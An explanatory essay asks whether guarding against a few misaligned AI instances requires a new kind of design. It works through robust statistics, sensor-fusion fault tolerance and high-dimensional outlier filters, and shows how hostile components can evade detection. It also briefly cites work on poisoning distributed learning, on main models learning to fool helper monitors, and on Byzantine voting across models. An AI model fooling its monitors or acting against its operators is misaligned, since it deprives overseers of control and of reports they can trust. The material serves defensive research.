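# Whether guarding against a few misaligned instances changes system design in kind

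## The question, and four ways a design can change in kind

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose parts sometimes fail. Most of it concerns accidents, such as a corroded wire, a full disk or a crashed program. A smaller body of work covers systems in which some parts work against the rest. Researchers have started to apply that work to AI, because one AI system may now consist of many running copies of a model, and nobody can guarantee that every copy will behave. The question is whether guarding against a few misaligned copies requires a different kind of design or only the usual design with more margin.

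A tank with ten temperature sensors illustrates most of the problem. A controller averages the ten readings. The tank is at 20 degrees, and nine of the sensors are working but slightly noisy. They report 19.6, 19.7 and so on up to 20.4, which adds up to 180. The tenth sensor sends false readings. If it reports 1,020 degrees, the average is 120. Whoever controls that sensor can produce any average m by having it report 10m − 180, so an average of 35 takes a report of 170.

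Now suppose the controller uses the median, which is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth readings when all ten are sorted. A report of 1,020 is then just the highest of the ten, as a report of 21 would be, so the median is 20.05 either way. A report that is far too low gives 19.95. No single report can move the median outside that range.

The average is still a sensible choice when all ten sensors work properly. If their errors follow a bell curve, the average is more accurate than the median, because the median is almost unaffected by how far the outer readings are from the middle.

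### Unlucky parts and hostile parts

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, describes a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, down to the level where someone decides to stop looking inside. A component can be a sensor, a computer, a data point, a participant in a protocol or an instance, meaning one running copy of an AI model with its own task and context. An instance is misaligned when it acts against its operators' intentions, whether because of lasting goals, something in its context or a takeover by an outsider. The letter f stands for the number of components that a designer assumes to be hostile, and ε for their share of the total. In the tank, f is 1 and ε is 0.1.

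The same taxonomy separates fault prevention, which keeps faults from arising, from fault tolerance, which avoids failures even when faults are present. Training a model to behave well is fault prevention. Hardening, which means changing a system so that it keeps working acceptably when some components are hostile, is fault tolerance.

How hard that is depends on what a faulty component can do. With a crash fault, the component stops responding but never sends anything false. With a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including sending false messages and coordinating with other faulty components. According to Avižienis and colleagues, engineers of dependable systems came to see that accidental faults were only part of their problem. Security engineers had already been dealing with the other part, deliberate faults. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan’s Computer*, compare ordinary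 engineering, where things go wrong as in Murphy's law, with writing programs for a network under an opponent's control. Such a network may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their examples are exchanges of two to five messages in which serious errors went unnoticed for twelve and seventeen years.

An aircraft accident shows how much the timing of a fault matters. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 abruptly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers and nine of its twelve crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains why. Three redundant units measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed, the computers used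 a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well except when one unit produced repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart, as a faulty unit happened to do that day.

It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The ATSB found that the flaw was within the certification rules, which allow a hazard this severe if it is rare enough. But an opponent who knew the code could have triggered the flaw on any flight with two well-timed spikes.

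Hostile components can also act together. Suppose each of the tank's ten sensors has an independent 1 percent chance of failing by accident. The median stays reliable until five of the ten readings are bad, a share statisticians call its breakdown point, and the chance of five or more sensors failing at once is about one in forty million. That probability doesn't apply to someone who has taken over five sensors and can make them all report the same false temperature, whereas accidental errors tend to scatter in both directions and partly cancel.

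So the useful measure against hostile faults is the worst-case loss, which is the loss when the hostile components do the most damage they can. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) rates methods of merging sensor readings by the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can introduce. By contrast, the A330's flight computers passed certification under rules that used probabilities.

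### Four things that "different in kind" can mean

Someone who says that a system needs a qualitatively different design once a few parts may be hostile could mean any of these:

1. A jump in loss: the old design's worst-case loss leaps as soon as ε exceeds zero.
2. A change of form: the best design for a small ε is no longer a version of the best design for ε = 0.
3. A jump in resources: the system suddenly needs more components, computation or communication to do the same job.
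4. A smaller goal: some guarantee that was within reach at ε = 0 is out of reach, and the designer has to settle for less, for example a detected failure where there used to be a correct answer.

Let L(d, ε) be the worst-case loss of a design d when a share ε is hostile, and let d₀ be a design that does best when nothing is hostile. The loss jumps if L(d₀, ε) does not approach L(d₀, 0) as ε shrinks towards zero. This happens with averaging. If one sensor in a million is hostile, it can still decide the result by exaggerating its reading a million times as much, which offsets its one-in-a-million weight in the average.

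That is a fact about the old design, and the tank's new design can be very similar. The controller sorts the ten readings, drops the highest and the lowest, and averages the other eight. On the numbers above, the liar can now push the result up to 20.05 or down to 19.95, the same as with the median. This method is called a trimmed mean. Dropping no readings gives the plain average, and dropping four from each end gives the median. Preparing for one liar means raising the number dropped from each end from zero to one. With a thousand sensors and one liar, the controller drops only two readings, and when every sensor is honest the result hardly differs from the plain average.

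An even cruder repair keeps the average but limits the readings that go into it. If the tank cannot physically be colder than 0 degrees or hotter than 50, the controller can cut every reading off at those limits before averaging. The liar can then get the average up to 23 or down to 18. An error of three degrees may still be too much for whatever is in the tank, but the liar can now shift the average by at most 50ε. That bound goes to zero as ε does, so this one-line check removes the jump in loss.

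So loss can jump without a change of form. Sorting is arguably already a new kind of operation, and there is no sharp line. A workable test is whether an engineer can get from the old design to the new one by changing a setting or adding a part and leaving the rest alone. Trimming and the cut-off can both be added this way, so by this test neither changes the form. A better candidate would be a design in which the controller no longer merges readings and other sensors must confirm a reading before it counts.

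Resources can jump without a change of form too. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, lets each sensor report an interval, which contains the true value if the sensor works. The controller finds the smallest and the largest values that lie in at least n − f of the n intervals, and takes the range between them. How many sensors it needs to survive one bad one depends on how the bad one can fail:

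| What the faulty sensor can do | Sensors needed when f = 1 |
|---|---|
| Fail only in a way that the controller can detect | 2 |
| Report a wrong interval, but not an excessively wide one | 3 |
| Report anything | 4 |

The last row needs an extra sensor because a faulty sensor can report an absurdly wide interval, and with only three sensors the merged result can become just as wide. Only the number of sensors changes, not the merging rule. Whether this feels like a jump depends on how many sensors a system already has. A plant with a single thermometer has to buy three more, while the tank already has ten, enough by the same formula to handle three faulty sensors that may report any interval.

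Without the extra components, a design has to aim for less. Suppose a tank has two temperature sensors, one of which may be hostile and report false values. If they read 20 and 35, the controller can't tell which is right, so the best it can do is raise an alarm and shut the process down. Avižienis and colleagues call this a signalled failure, as opposed to one that nobody notices. The guarantee has weakened from "the right temperature" to "the right temperature or an alarm", and the hostile sensor can now trigger the alarm at any time. A chemical plant can probably tolerate that, but an aircraft at 37,000 feet can't stop and wait for a technician.

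Marzullo gives a subtler case, in which a safety rule requires a relief valve to be open exactly when the pressure exceeds a limit. If the controller knows the pressure only as a range, it cannot keep that rule, because the range may include values on both sides of the limit. Marzullo chooses to open the valve if any value in the range is too high, and accepts that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. Ordinary sensor imprecision is enough to cause this, but a sensor that reports false values can widen the range and so increase the number of unnecessary openings.

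### How the question reached AI alignment

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who designs learning algorithms that withstand Byzantine faults, brought the subject to an alignment audience in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Byzantine Generals’ Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019). He gave the example of a billionaire walking into a room of poorly paid academics, which makes the people in the room millionaires on average. The arithmetic is the same as for the tank. El Mhamdi's point was that the usual ways of training one model on many machines also rely on averaging, so a single malicious participant can poison the result.

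El Mhamdi thought this an easier problem than giving a machine the right values, since it allows proofs, but he also said that "safety never comes for free". Defences that discard suspicious contributions also discard honest ones, which slows learning. The people he had talked to were split on whether a superintelligent system could be poisoned, and some held that it would be immune by definition. He changed his mind about three times in three months before concluding that it would not be immune, because even a superintelligence would have to learn under time limits.

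FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, made the link to system design more directly in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment proposals use helper models to train or check a main model, and fail if the main model learns to fool the helpers. FAR.AI cited evidence from the game of Go that greater ability would not fix this. An attacking program beat the superhuman program KataGo in 97 percent of games, despite being trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. FAR.AI put the chance that nobody ever solves this kind of vulnerability at 35 percent, which it labelled a subjective guess.

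Its proposal was "fault tolerant alignment", by analogy with computer security, where one can either fix each hole in a program or limit what the program is allowed to do, so that a hole does less damage. In practice, this means keeping the main model separate from its helpers and using several different kinds of helper. Some helpers may fail, as long as at least one works and gives a warning. This is already a smaller goal in the sense above, because the helpers only need to produce a warning, not a correct verdict. According to the essay, however, an input that fools one model often fools others, so a set of similar helpers offers less protection than their number suggests.

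In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running several models on the same input and acting only on an output that enough of them agree on. They say that tolerating one bad model takes four times the computation, and they warn that the guarantee no longer holds if a single flaw makes more models fail at once than the design allows for.

### The argument for starting over

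With AI instances as the components, the case for a new kind of design goes like this:

- P1. Nobody can rule out a small share of misaligned instances.
- P2. A design that is best when all components are good fails badly when one is bad.
- P3. The best design for a small share of hostile components differs in kind from the best design for none.
- Conclusion. Adding safety measures one at a time to an existing system will not reach the best design.

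Most of P1 is modest, but the word "small" needs scrutiny because every defence of the tank relies on a majority of the sensors being honest. With shared flaws, deVadoss and Artzt warn, the share of bad sensors may be either zero or nearly all of them.

P2, the claim that loss jumps, holds for the plain average but not for the average with a cut-off at 0 and 50 degrees. When all ten sensors work properly and the tank stays well within those limits, the two designs give identical results. They are therefore equally good at ε = 0, but only the plain average fails badly when a sensor sends false readings. P2 thus holds for only some of the designs that are best in good conditions, and an engineer who knows this can choose one that avoids the jump.

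P3 needs its own evidence, because the tank satisfies the plain version of P2 and still needs only a trimmed mean. It also matters what P3's defenders mean by "differs in kind". If they mean only that the hardened system needs four sensors instead of one, P3 may well be true, but adding three sensors is the sort of step that, according to the conclusion, will not work.

Even a true change of form would not be enough, because the conclusion also requires that no series of additions leads from the old design to the new one. Marzullo offers a partial counterexample, a method for turning a control program that cannot tolerate sensor failures into one that can. Much of the method is addition. The engineer replaces each sensor with several independent ones and puts the merging rule between them and the program. But the engineer must also revise the specification, because rules like the one for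 the relief valve no longer make sense as written, and the program has to follow the revised version. Marzullo states explicitly that this revision cannot be automated. Someone has to decide whether a valve that opens needlessly is better than one that stays shut too long.

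## Estimating one quantity when a few data points are false

Estimating one number from many readings allows an exact test of P3, the claim that the best design for a few hostile components differs in kind from the best design for none. Statisticians have worked out the best estimation method for each share ε of false data, so the test is whether that method changes abruptly or gradually as ε rises from zero.

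Most of this work uses a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. With probability 1 − ε, a reading is honest and follows a bell curve, written Φ, around the true value. With probability ε, it comes from some other distribution H, about which nobody knows anything. The readings as a whole then follow the mixture

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

For simplicity, let the honest errors have a standard deviation of 1. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, points out that the proportion of readings below any given level differs by at most ε between F and Φ. The average of F, however, can take any value.

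The breakdown point gives a first ranking of methods. It is the smallest share of hostile data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth: 1/n for the average of n readings, 1/2 for the median, and about α for a trimmed mean that drops a fraction α from each end. (Loh counts the largest share that a method survives, which makes the average's score 0.) Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion, and it omits what matters most here, how large the error gets when the hostile share is well below that point.

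### Limiting each reading's pull

The average of a set of readings is the value T at which the signed distances from T to the readings (positive above T, negative below) add up to zero. A reading a thousand degrees away pulls on T a thousand times as hard as a reading one degree away. Huber's method uses the same sum but caps the size of each distance at a limit k, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary measurement error. It belongs to a family called M-estimators, which differ in how strongly a reading pulls at each distance.

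In the tank from the previous section, the nine honest readings have a standard deviation of about 0.27 degrees. With k = 1.14, no reading can contribute more than 0.31 degrees to the sum, in either direction. Suppose the tenth sensor reports 1,020 and the controller first tries T = 20. The honest distances cancel and the hostile sensor contributes +0.31, so T is too low. The controller raises T until the sum is zero, at T = 20.05. The result is the same if the tenth sensor reports 21, and the median and the trimmed mean also gave 20.05.

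A tight limit restrains hostile readings but also wastes information from honest ones. To find the best compromise, Huber first assumed that H is symmetric, so that false readings are too high as often as they are too low. They then add scatter to the estimate without shifting it in either direction, and the natural loss is the estimate's variance. On a scale where the average of clean readings has variance 1, the average of contaminated readings has variance

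(1 − ε) + ε × (mean square of the false errors).

The variance has no upper bound when any positive fraction ε of the readings is false. If accurate readings have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and one reading in a million is false with a standard deviation of 10,000, the variance is 101.

With clipping, a false reading contributes at most k² to the scatter, however wild it is. Loh's slides give the resulting worst case:

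V = [(1 − ε)A + εk²] / [(1 − ε)B]².

Here A is the mean square of the honest errors after clipping, and B is the share of honest readings that fall within the limit. For ε = 1 percent and k = 1.945, A is 0.910 and B is 0.948, which gives V = 1.065. No other k does better at this ε. The best k is the one that satisfies

1/(1 − ε) = 2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k,

where Φ(k) is the probability that an honest error is below k and φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k. At k = 1.945 the right-hand side is 0.9482 + 0.0619 = 1.0101, which is 1/0.99. Solving the equation for other shares gives this table:

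| Hostile share ε | Best limit k | Worst-case variance | Variance if all readings are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit (plain average) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.1% | 2.630 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 1% | 1.945 | 1.07 | 1.012 |
| 5% | 1.399 | 1.26 | 1.047 |
| 10% | 1.140 | 1.49 | 1.081 |

The last column shows how much protection increases the estimate's variance when no readings are false. Guarding against 1 percent false readings increases it by 1.2 percent, so 1,012 readings are needed to match the precision of an unprotected estimate from 1,000. As k approaches zero, the method becomes the median, which increases the variance by 57 percent.

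So the old design's loss jumps from 1 to infinity as soon as ε is positive, while the best design's loss rises gently from 1. The best design also changes smoothly, from the average towards the median. An engineer can write one program for the whole table and treat the plain average as the setting where k is infinite. Changing a setting is therefore enough, so by the previous section's test the form of the design does not change. On this problem, P2 is true of the average and P3 is false.

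Huber's result is also stronger than a ranking of limits. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes it as a saddle point, meaning that neither the party choosing the estimator nor the party choosing the mixture gains by deviating. The most damaging mixture, F, looks like a bell curve in the middle, with fairly light tails that fall off exponentially. No estimator beats the clipped one against F, and the clipped one does at least as well against any other mixture in the model as it does against F. A party trying to do damage gains nothing from extreme values, because a reading just past the limit pulls the estimate as hard as one a thousand degrees away.

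The limit is k standard deviations, but the controller usually has to estimate the standard deviation from the same readings. If it uses the ordinary formula on all ten, the report of 1,020 inflates the standard deviation to 316 degrees and the limit to 360, and the estimate ends up near 60 degrees. A filter that discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the average, before the final average is taken, can fail in the same way. The report of 1,020 raises both the average, to 120, and the standard deviation, so it is only 2.85 standard deviations from the average. No reading among ten can be further out than that, so the filter never discards anything. Loh warns of a related effect called masking, where several outliers keep one another from being detected.

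The fix is to measure the spread robustly too. Hampel's "median deviation" is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation on clean data. For the tank, this gives a spread of 0.37 degrees, and the clipped estimate is again 20.05. The fix still adds to the original method rather than replacing it, but it has to cover every quantity that the false reading affects. Hampel mentions users of least-squares programs, the standard tool for fitting curves to data, who needed to suppress outliers, found no help in the statistics they knew, and reached "a remarkably good solution" by trial and error.

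### When the false readings all lean the same way

Assuming that false readings fall evenly above and below the true value underestimates an opponent. Someone who wants the tank to overheat will make every sensor they control report too low a temperature. This creates a bias, a consistent error in one direction, which collecting more readings does not average away.

If the aim is to make the worst-case bias as small as possible, the best method is the median, whatever the value of ε. Huber proved this too, for all methods whose answer moves by c when every reading moves by c. The worst that false readings can do to the median is to lie all on one side of it. It then settles at the point b where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which means

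b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

For ε = 1 percent, b is about 0.013 standard deviations. With the tank's sensors, that is three or four thousandths of a degree.

No method can beat this, because the data may not determine the answer. Suppose the true temperature could be either 20 + b or 20 − b degrees. The two bell curves overlap almost completely, and a hostile 1 percent of the readings can make up the difference between them. The controller then receives the same distribution of readings in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least b in one of them. Here hardening means accepting a smaller goal, the last of the four senses in the previous section. With honest sensors, enough readings bring the error as close to zero as desired, but a hostile 1 percent puts a floor under the error, which falls to zero as ε does.

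A party that can read all the sensors before choosing which 1 percent to falsify does about twice as much harm. It can replace readings below the median with very high ones, which moves the median to what was the 51st percentile, 0.025 standard deviations too high. Huber's model does not cover this case, because in that model a reading's value does not affect whether it is falsified.

By this measure the best design does jump. The usual choice is the average at ε = 0 and the median at any positive ε, with no range of ε in which a clipped estimator between the two is best. P3's defenders could fairly cite this, but the jump is partly due to a change of criterion. The average and the median both have zero bias at ε = 0, so the average is chosen only for its lower variance, whereas at positive ε the choice depends on bias alone.

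With a finite number of readings, bias and variance both matter. One common measure of total error adds the squared bias to the variance divided by the number of readings. With ε = 1 percent, the clipped estimator with k = 1.945 has a worst-case bias of 0.021 and a worst-case variance of 1.07, while the median has 0.013 and 1.60. By this measure, the clipped estimator is more accurate up to about 2,000 readings, and the median is more accurate beyond that. At 10,000 readings, the median's random error has shrunk to the size of its bias, and more data help little.

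Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, worked out the best compromise for many cases, allowing the contamination to be one-sided. They looked for the method that gives the shortest interval sure to contain the true value 95 percent of the time, even under the worst contamination. Their exact answer has a complicated formula, but in every case they tried, plain clipping came extremely close to it. Only the limit had to change. For ε = 5 percent the best limits are:

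| Readings | Best limit k |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.158 |
| 40 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.838 |
| 500 | 0.552 |

Huber's variance criterion gives a limit of 1.399 for the same ε, regardless of the number of readings. When bias also counts, the best limit falls towards the median as data accumulate, because bias comes to matter more than variance. For a fixed number of readings, the best method approaches the average as ε shrinks, because the bias becomes negligible next to the random error. The sudden switch to the median at ε = 0 therefore occurs only in the limiting case of unlimited data. Whether the best design changes abruptly depends on what the engineer wants to minimise and on the number of readings, but even an abrupt change is made by adjusting the same limit.

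Using the wrong criterion can do more harm than setting k slightly wrong. Fraiman and his co-authors simulated 10,000 data sets for each of several sizes, with all the false readings four standard deviations above the true value. For each set they computed a clipped estimate with k = 1.345 and the usual 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for random scatter but not for bias. With 10 percent false readings, the interval contained the true value 91 percent of the time for sets of 20 but only 39 percent of the time for sets of 200, because the larger sets gave narrower intervals around the wrong value. The estimator was robust by any ordinary standard, and the mistake was to use an interval that ignored its bias.

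### Tukey's example, where nobody is hostile

A small share of bad data can also change which method is best even when the bad data are mild. The best-known example, from a 1960 paper by John Tukey, concerns measuring the spread of readings rather than their centre. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, while the mean deviation is the average distance itself. The astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean deviation in 1914, and the statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that using it on bell-curve data wastes about 12 percent of the observations compared with using the standard deviation.

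Tukey mixed in a small share of readings with the same centre but three times the spread. According to Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, he asked readers to guess whether the mean deviation would gain or lose ground, and told them to think long and carefully before turning over two pages for the answer. It gains, and very quickly. To compare the two measures fairly, divide the variance of each by the square of the value it settles on. Apart from a factor of 1/n, the results are

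- standard deviation: ¼ [3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1]
- mean deviation: π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1

At ε = 0 these are 0.500 and 0.571, whose ratio is Fisher's 88 percent. They become equal, at 0.582, when ε is about 0.175 percent. So small an ε is enough because the precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the errors. An error three times as large therefore counts 81 times as much, which is the source of the 80 in the first formula. Huber and Ronchetti's textbook *Robust Statistics* (2011) states that 2 bad observations in 1,000 are enough to offset the standard deviation's advantage. In its table, the mean deviation is 44 percent more efficient at ε = 1 percent and about twice as efficient at 5 percent.

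Sources disagree on the crossing point. *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (David, 1998) gives 0.8 percent. Kafadar attributes 1.8 percent to Tukey and adds that the correct value, due to Huber, is 0.18 percent, which is also Hampel's figure. *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) gives only an upper bound of 1 percent. The formulas show that 0.18 percent is correct, since the mean deviation is already 35 percent more efficient than the standard deviation at 0.8 percent contamination and 70 percent more efficient at 1.8 percent. The 1.8 percent figure looks like the correct one with a zero missing, but the origin of the 0.8 percent figure is less clear.

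The example is often cited to show that tiny impurities can overturn an optimal method, and they do, but the change is gradual. The standard deviation's relative variance rises from 0.500 to 0.582 as ε goes from zero to the point where the mean deviation overtakes it. A single false reading can still make the mean deviation arbitrarily large, just as it can the standard deviation. An engineer who tested both against Tukey's mild errors and picked the better one would therefore have no protection against a hostile sensor.

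The same mild errors do less harm to estimates of the centre. Hampel reports that when they make up 10 percent of the data, the average is about 70 percent efficient, roughly level with the median. A trimmed mean that drops 6 percent of the data from each end stays above about 95 percent efficiency for any share of errors from zero to 10 percent. The engineer can therefore use one fixed setting across this range without knowing ε.

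### Choosing the share to guard against

Every entry in Huber's table assumes a known ε. For ordinary mistakes, there is evidence about its size. Hampel collected figures from several fields, including 8 to 12 percent gross errors in a spot check of medical data at a clinic, and 5 percent certain plus 2 percent suspected errors in readings of earthquake records. One industrial data set of about 3,000 points had no visible errors, but the statistician who reported it considered it exceptional. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values are the rule.

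Huber thought some of his successors had become too cautious. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) says that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50 percent is just as foolish as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5 percent. He goes further in the preface to the textbook's second edition, calling the pursuit of the highest possible breakdown point misguided and overly pessimistic. This seems right for measuring instruments and copying errors, but it is less convincing for hostile components, because past error rates are a poor guide to how many sensors an opponent will take over.

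When estimating a single quantity, a clipping limit k chosen for a few false readings still gives some protection against many. If the spread is known or measured robustly, the clipped estimator has a breakdown point of 1/2 at any finite k, because each reading's influence is capped at k and false readings can't outweigh an honest majority. A loose limit does make the estimate less accurate when the hostile share ε is larger than planned. If an engineer sets k = 1.945 for a hostile share of 1 percent and the real share is 20 percent, the estimate can be off by 0.52 standard deviations, while the median would be off by at most 0.32. On clean data, however, this limit adds only 1.2 percent to the variance, compared with 57 percent for the median.

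Huber reports that Tukey advised running a classical method and a robust one side by side, and thinking hard when they differ by enough to matter. For the tank, the display would show the plain average next to the clipped estimate. An operator who saw an average of 120 beside an estimate of 20.05 would know at once that some sensor needed attention. A sensor with a subtler false reading of 20.5 would shift the average by only 0.05 degrees and raise no suspicion, but it would also do almost no damage, because there is only one quantity to estimate. With thousands of quantities, such small errors can add up to significant damage.

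## Why protecting each coordinate separately fails in many dimensions

Suppose a plant has 10,000 tanks and many inspection devices. Each device measures the temperature of every tank, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. One device in a hundred is hostile, so ε is 1 percent, and the controller must estimate the true temperatures from all the reports.

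Taking the median of the readings for each of the 10,000 tanks separately leaves a large combined error, because hostile devices can bias all the medians at the same time. This is true even though the median is the best possible protection against bias for a single tank, where the devices can shift it by only about 0.013 degrees.

### How 10,000 small errors add up

Statisticians treat a device's report as a point in a space with d = 10,000 dimensions, one coordinate for each tank. They usually measure an estimate's error by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate errors. An error of 0.0127 in every coordinate has a length of 0.0127 × √10,000, or about 1.27. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give the general rule that the error of the coordinate-by-coordinate median can be of order ε√d, even with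 unlimited data.

An operator looking at one tank would never notice an error of 0.013 degrees. But if the controller adds up the 10,000 estimates to track the plant's total heat, the sum is off by 127 degrees, because the errors are all in the same direction. The sum of a single honest device's readings has a standard deviation of only 100 degrees, because its independent errors partly cancel. Even with a hundred million reports, the controller would usually do better to pick one device at random and ignore the rest.

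Even the best rule for each tank leaves the plant as a whole badly protected. As the previous section showed, no rule for a single tank can guarantee an error below 0.0127 degrees. Hostile devices can force an error of that size in every tank at once, so any rule that looks at one tank's readings at a time has a total error of at least 1.27 for some combination of true temperatures. The medians already achieve this limit, so replacing them with another single-tank rule would not help.

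A method that analyzes each report as a whole can do far better. With unlimited data, the smallest achievable error is of order ε, or about 0.01, however many tanks there are. Methods that run in reasonable time reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is about 0.02 before constants.

### Hostile reports at an ordinary distance

Discarding every report that lies too far from the rest would not protect the controller, because a hostile report can lie as close to the centre as an honest one. Honest reports centre on the true temperatures. Each contains 10,000 errors of about one degree, so its distance from that centre is about √10,000 = 100, and 99.5 percent of honest reports have distances between 98 and 102. If every hostile device reports each tank as exactly one degree too warm, its report also has a distance of 100, and no single reading in it is unusual.

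These reports shift the plain average by 1 percent of 100, which is 1. The separate medians have a slightly larger error here, 1.27, but unlike the average, they protect against wild readings.

Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, use a similar example to argue that the problem in many dimensions is "qualitatively different" from the problem in one. In their example, even a statistician who knows which points lie within a chosen distance of the true mean, and averages only those, still has an error of order ε√d.

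What gives the hostile reports away is that they agree. Hostile reports of length 100 in random directions would mostly cancel out and do little harm, so Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a method need not find every hostile point. It has to find only groups that push the average the same way. Such a group cannot avoid raising the variance in the direction of its push. If the hostile reports all lie at distance D in one direction, the variance of all reports along that direction is

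(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D²,

and the average moves by εD. Without hostile devices the variance would be 1. For ε = 1 percent:

| Shift of the average | Distance D of the hostile reports | Variance in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |

The opponent can stay hidden only by doing little damage, even if the hostile reports differ from one another. Each hostile device could add half a degree to every tank and fill the rest of its report with random noise, so that the length is still 100 and no two hostile reports match. The average then moves by 0.5, and the variance along the common direction is still about 26.

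The evidence is in how the coordinates vary together, and none of it is visible in a single tank's readings. In each tank, the original attack adds 1 percent of readings that are one degree too high, and the variance stays at 1.00.

### The filter, step by step

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this observation into an algorithm that they call a filter. In the simplified form given by Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, it works like this:

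1. Compute the average of all reports and their covariance matrix, a table of how the readings for each pair of tanks vary together.
2. Find the direction in which the reports vary most. The variance in that direction is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.
3. If this variance exceeds 1 by no more than about ε log(1/ε), or 0.05 here, return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each report lies from the average along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more reports than a bell curve allows, and remove those reports.
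5. Go back to step 1 with the reports that remain.

The matrix has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. In the attack with D = 100, the honest reports lie within a few degrees of zero along the common direction and the hostile ones at 100, so a single pass removes all the hostile reports and almost no honest ones.

A more careful opponent would choose D = 3. The variance would then be 1.08, which is still over the limit, but some honest reports would lie as far from the average as the hostile ones. Of every million reports, 10,000 are hostile. If the filter removes everything more than 2.9 degrees from the average along this direction, it removes all 10,000 hostile reports and about 3,700 honest ones.

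The filter removes more bad reports than good ones because honest reports have a variance close to 1 in every direction, even after any small share of them is removed. The excess variance must therefore come from the hostile 1 percent. So few reports can add that much variance only if they are far from the mean, where honest reports are very rare because they follow a bell curve. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that there is always a cut-off at which at least two thirds of the removed reports are hostile. With 10,000 hostile reports per million, the filter can therefore remove at most 5,000 honest ones by the time it has removed all the hostile ones.

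Insisting on removing only hostile reports would be worse. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an earlier method that removed only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

Some hostile reports may survive the filter, but they can shift the average by at most 0.025 along any direction, because their average distance must be at most 2.5 for the variance to stay below 1.05. An opponent who can also delete honest reports can remove the highest 1 percent along some direction. This shifts the average by 0.027 and lowers the variance, so the filter detects nothing. The factor √log(1/ε) comes from these deletions. Readings in the outer 1 percent of a bell curve lie roughly √log(1/ε) standard deviations out, up to a constant, and the opponent gains that much by removing them.

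### From Tukey's median to the algorithms of 2016

John Tukey proposed a robust method for many dimensions in 1975. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a plane through the point can leave on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. The median has to be central in every direction, including diagonal ones, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading an attack thinly over all coordinates. For n reports in d dimensions, its error is of order √(d/n) + ε, which is the best possible.

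Computing it is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known general method explodes as the dimension d grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more direct alternative that takes an ordinary median along each of a set of directions and combines the results, but the number of directions grows roughly like 2 to the power d, which for 10,000 tanks is a number with over 3,000 digits.

Peter Huber complained about this in 1997. In a passage that Kamath quotes, he asked for a version usable "not merely on small, but also on medium sized regression problems", with about 2,000 observations of 50 variables. He thought this requirement ruled out all the recent proposals. Kamath writes that until 2016, every method either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew as a power of the dimension.

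That year, two groups independently found methods that avoid this failure. One group developed the filter, the first efficient method whose error does not depend on the dimension. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) presented the other method, which has error of order ε√log d, or about 0.03 in the plant.

Lai and his co-authors designed their method to withstand decoys, which are hostile points placed far out on both sides of the centre. Decoys raise the variance in one direction without moving the average, while the other hostile points shift the average in a different direction. The direction of greatest variance may then have nothing to do with the shift. The method first discards points at extreme distances, which limits the total variance that hostile points can add. It then splits the space into the half of the directions with the most variance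 and the half with the least. The plain average can't be far wrong in the low-variance half, because a large shift there would require high variance in every direction of the other half too, and hostile points can't add that much in total. The method keeps the average for the low-variance half and repeats the procedure on the other. After about 14 rounds, 10,000 dimensions are reduced to one, where an ordinary median is enough. The filter handles decoys more simply, by removing them and computing the covariance again.

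The filter was first developed in theory and needed changes before it was useful in practice. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018), first presented in 2017 by the same group, reports that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. The group added a search for a cut-off that removes roughly a share ε of the points, then tested the filter on artificial data with 10 percent false points and between 100 and 400 dimensions. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and a method that discards distant points all grew with the dimension, while the filter was almost as accurate as an average of only the honest points. However, the false points followed fixed patterns and did not adapt to the filter as a real opponent might.

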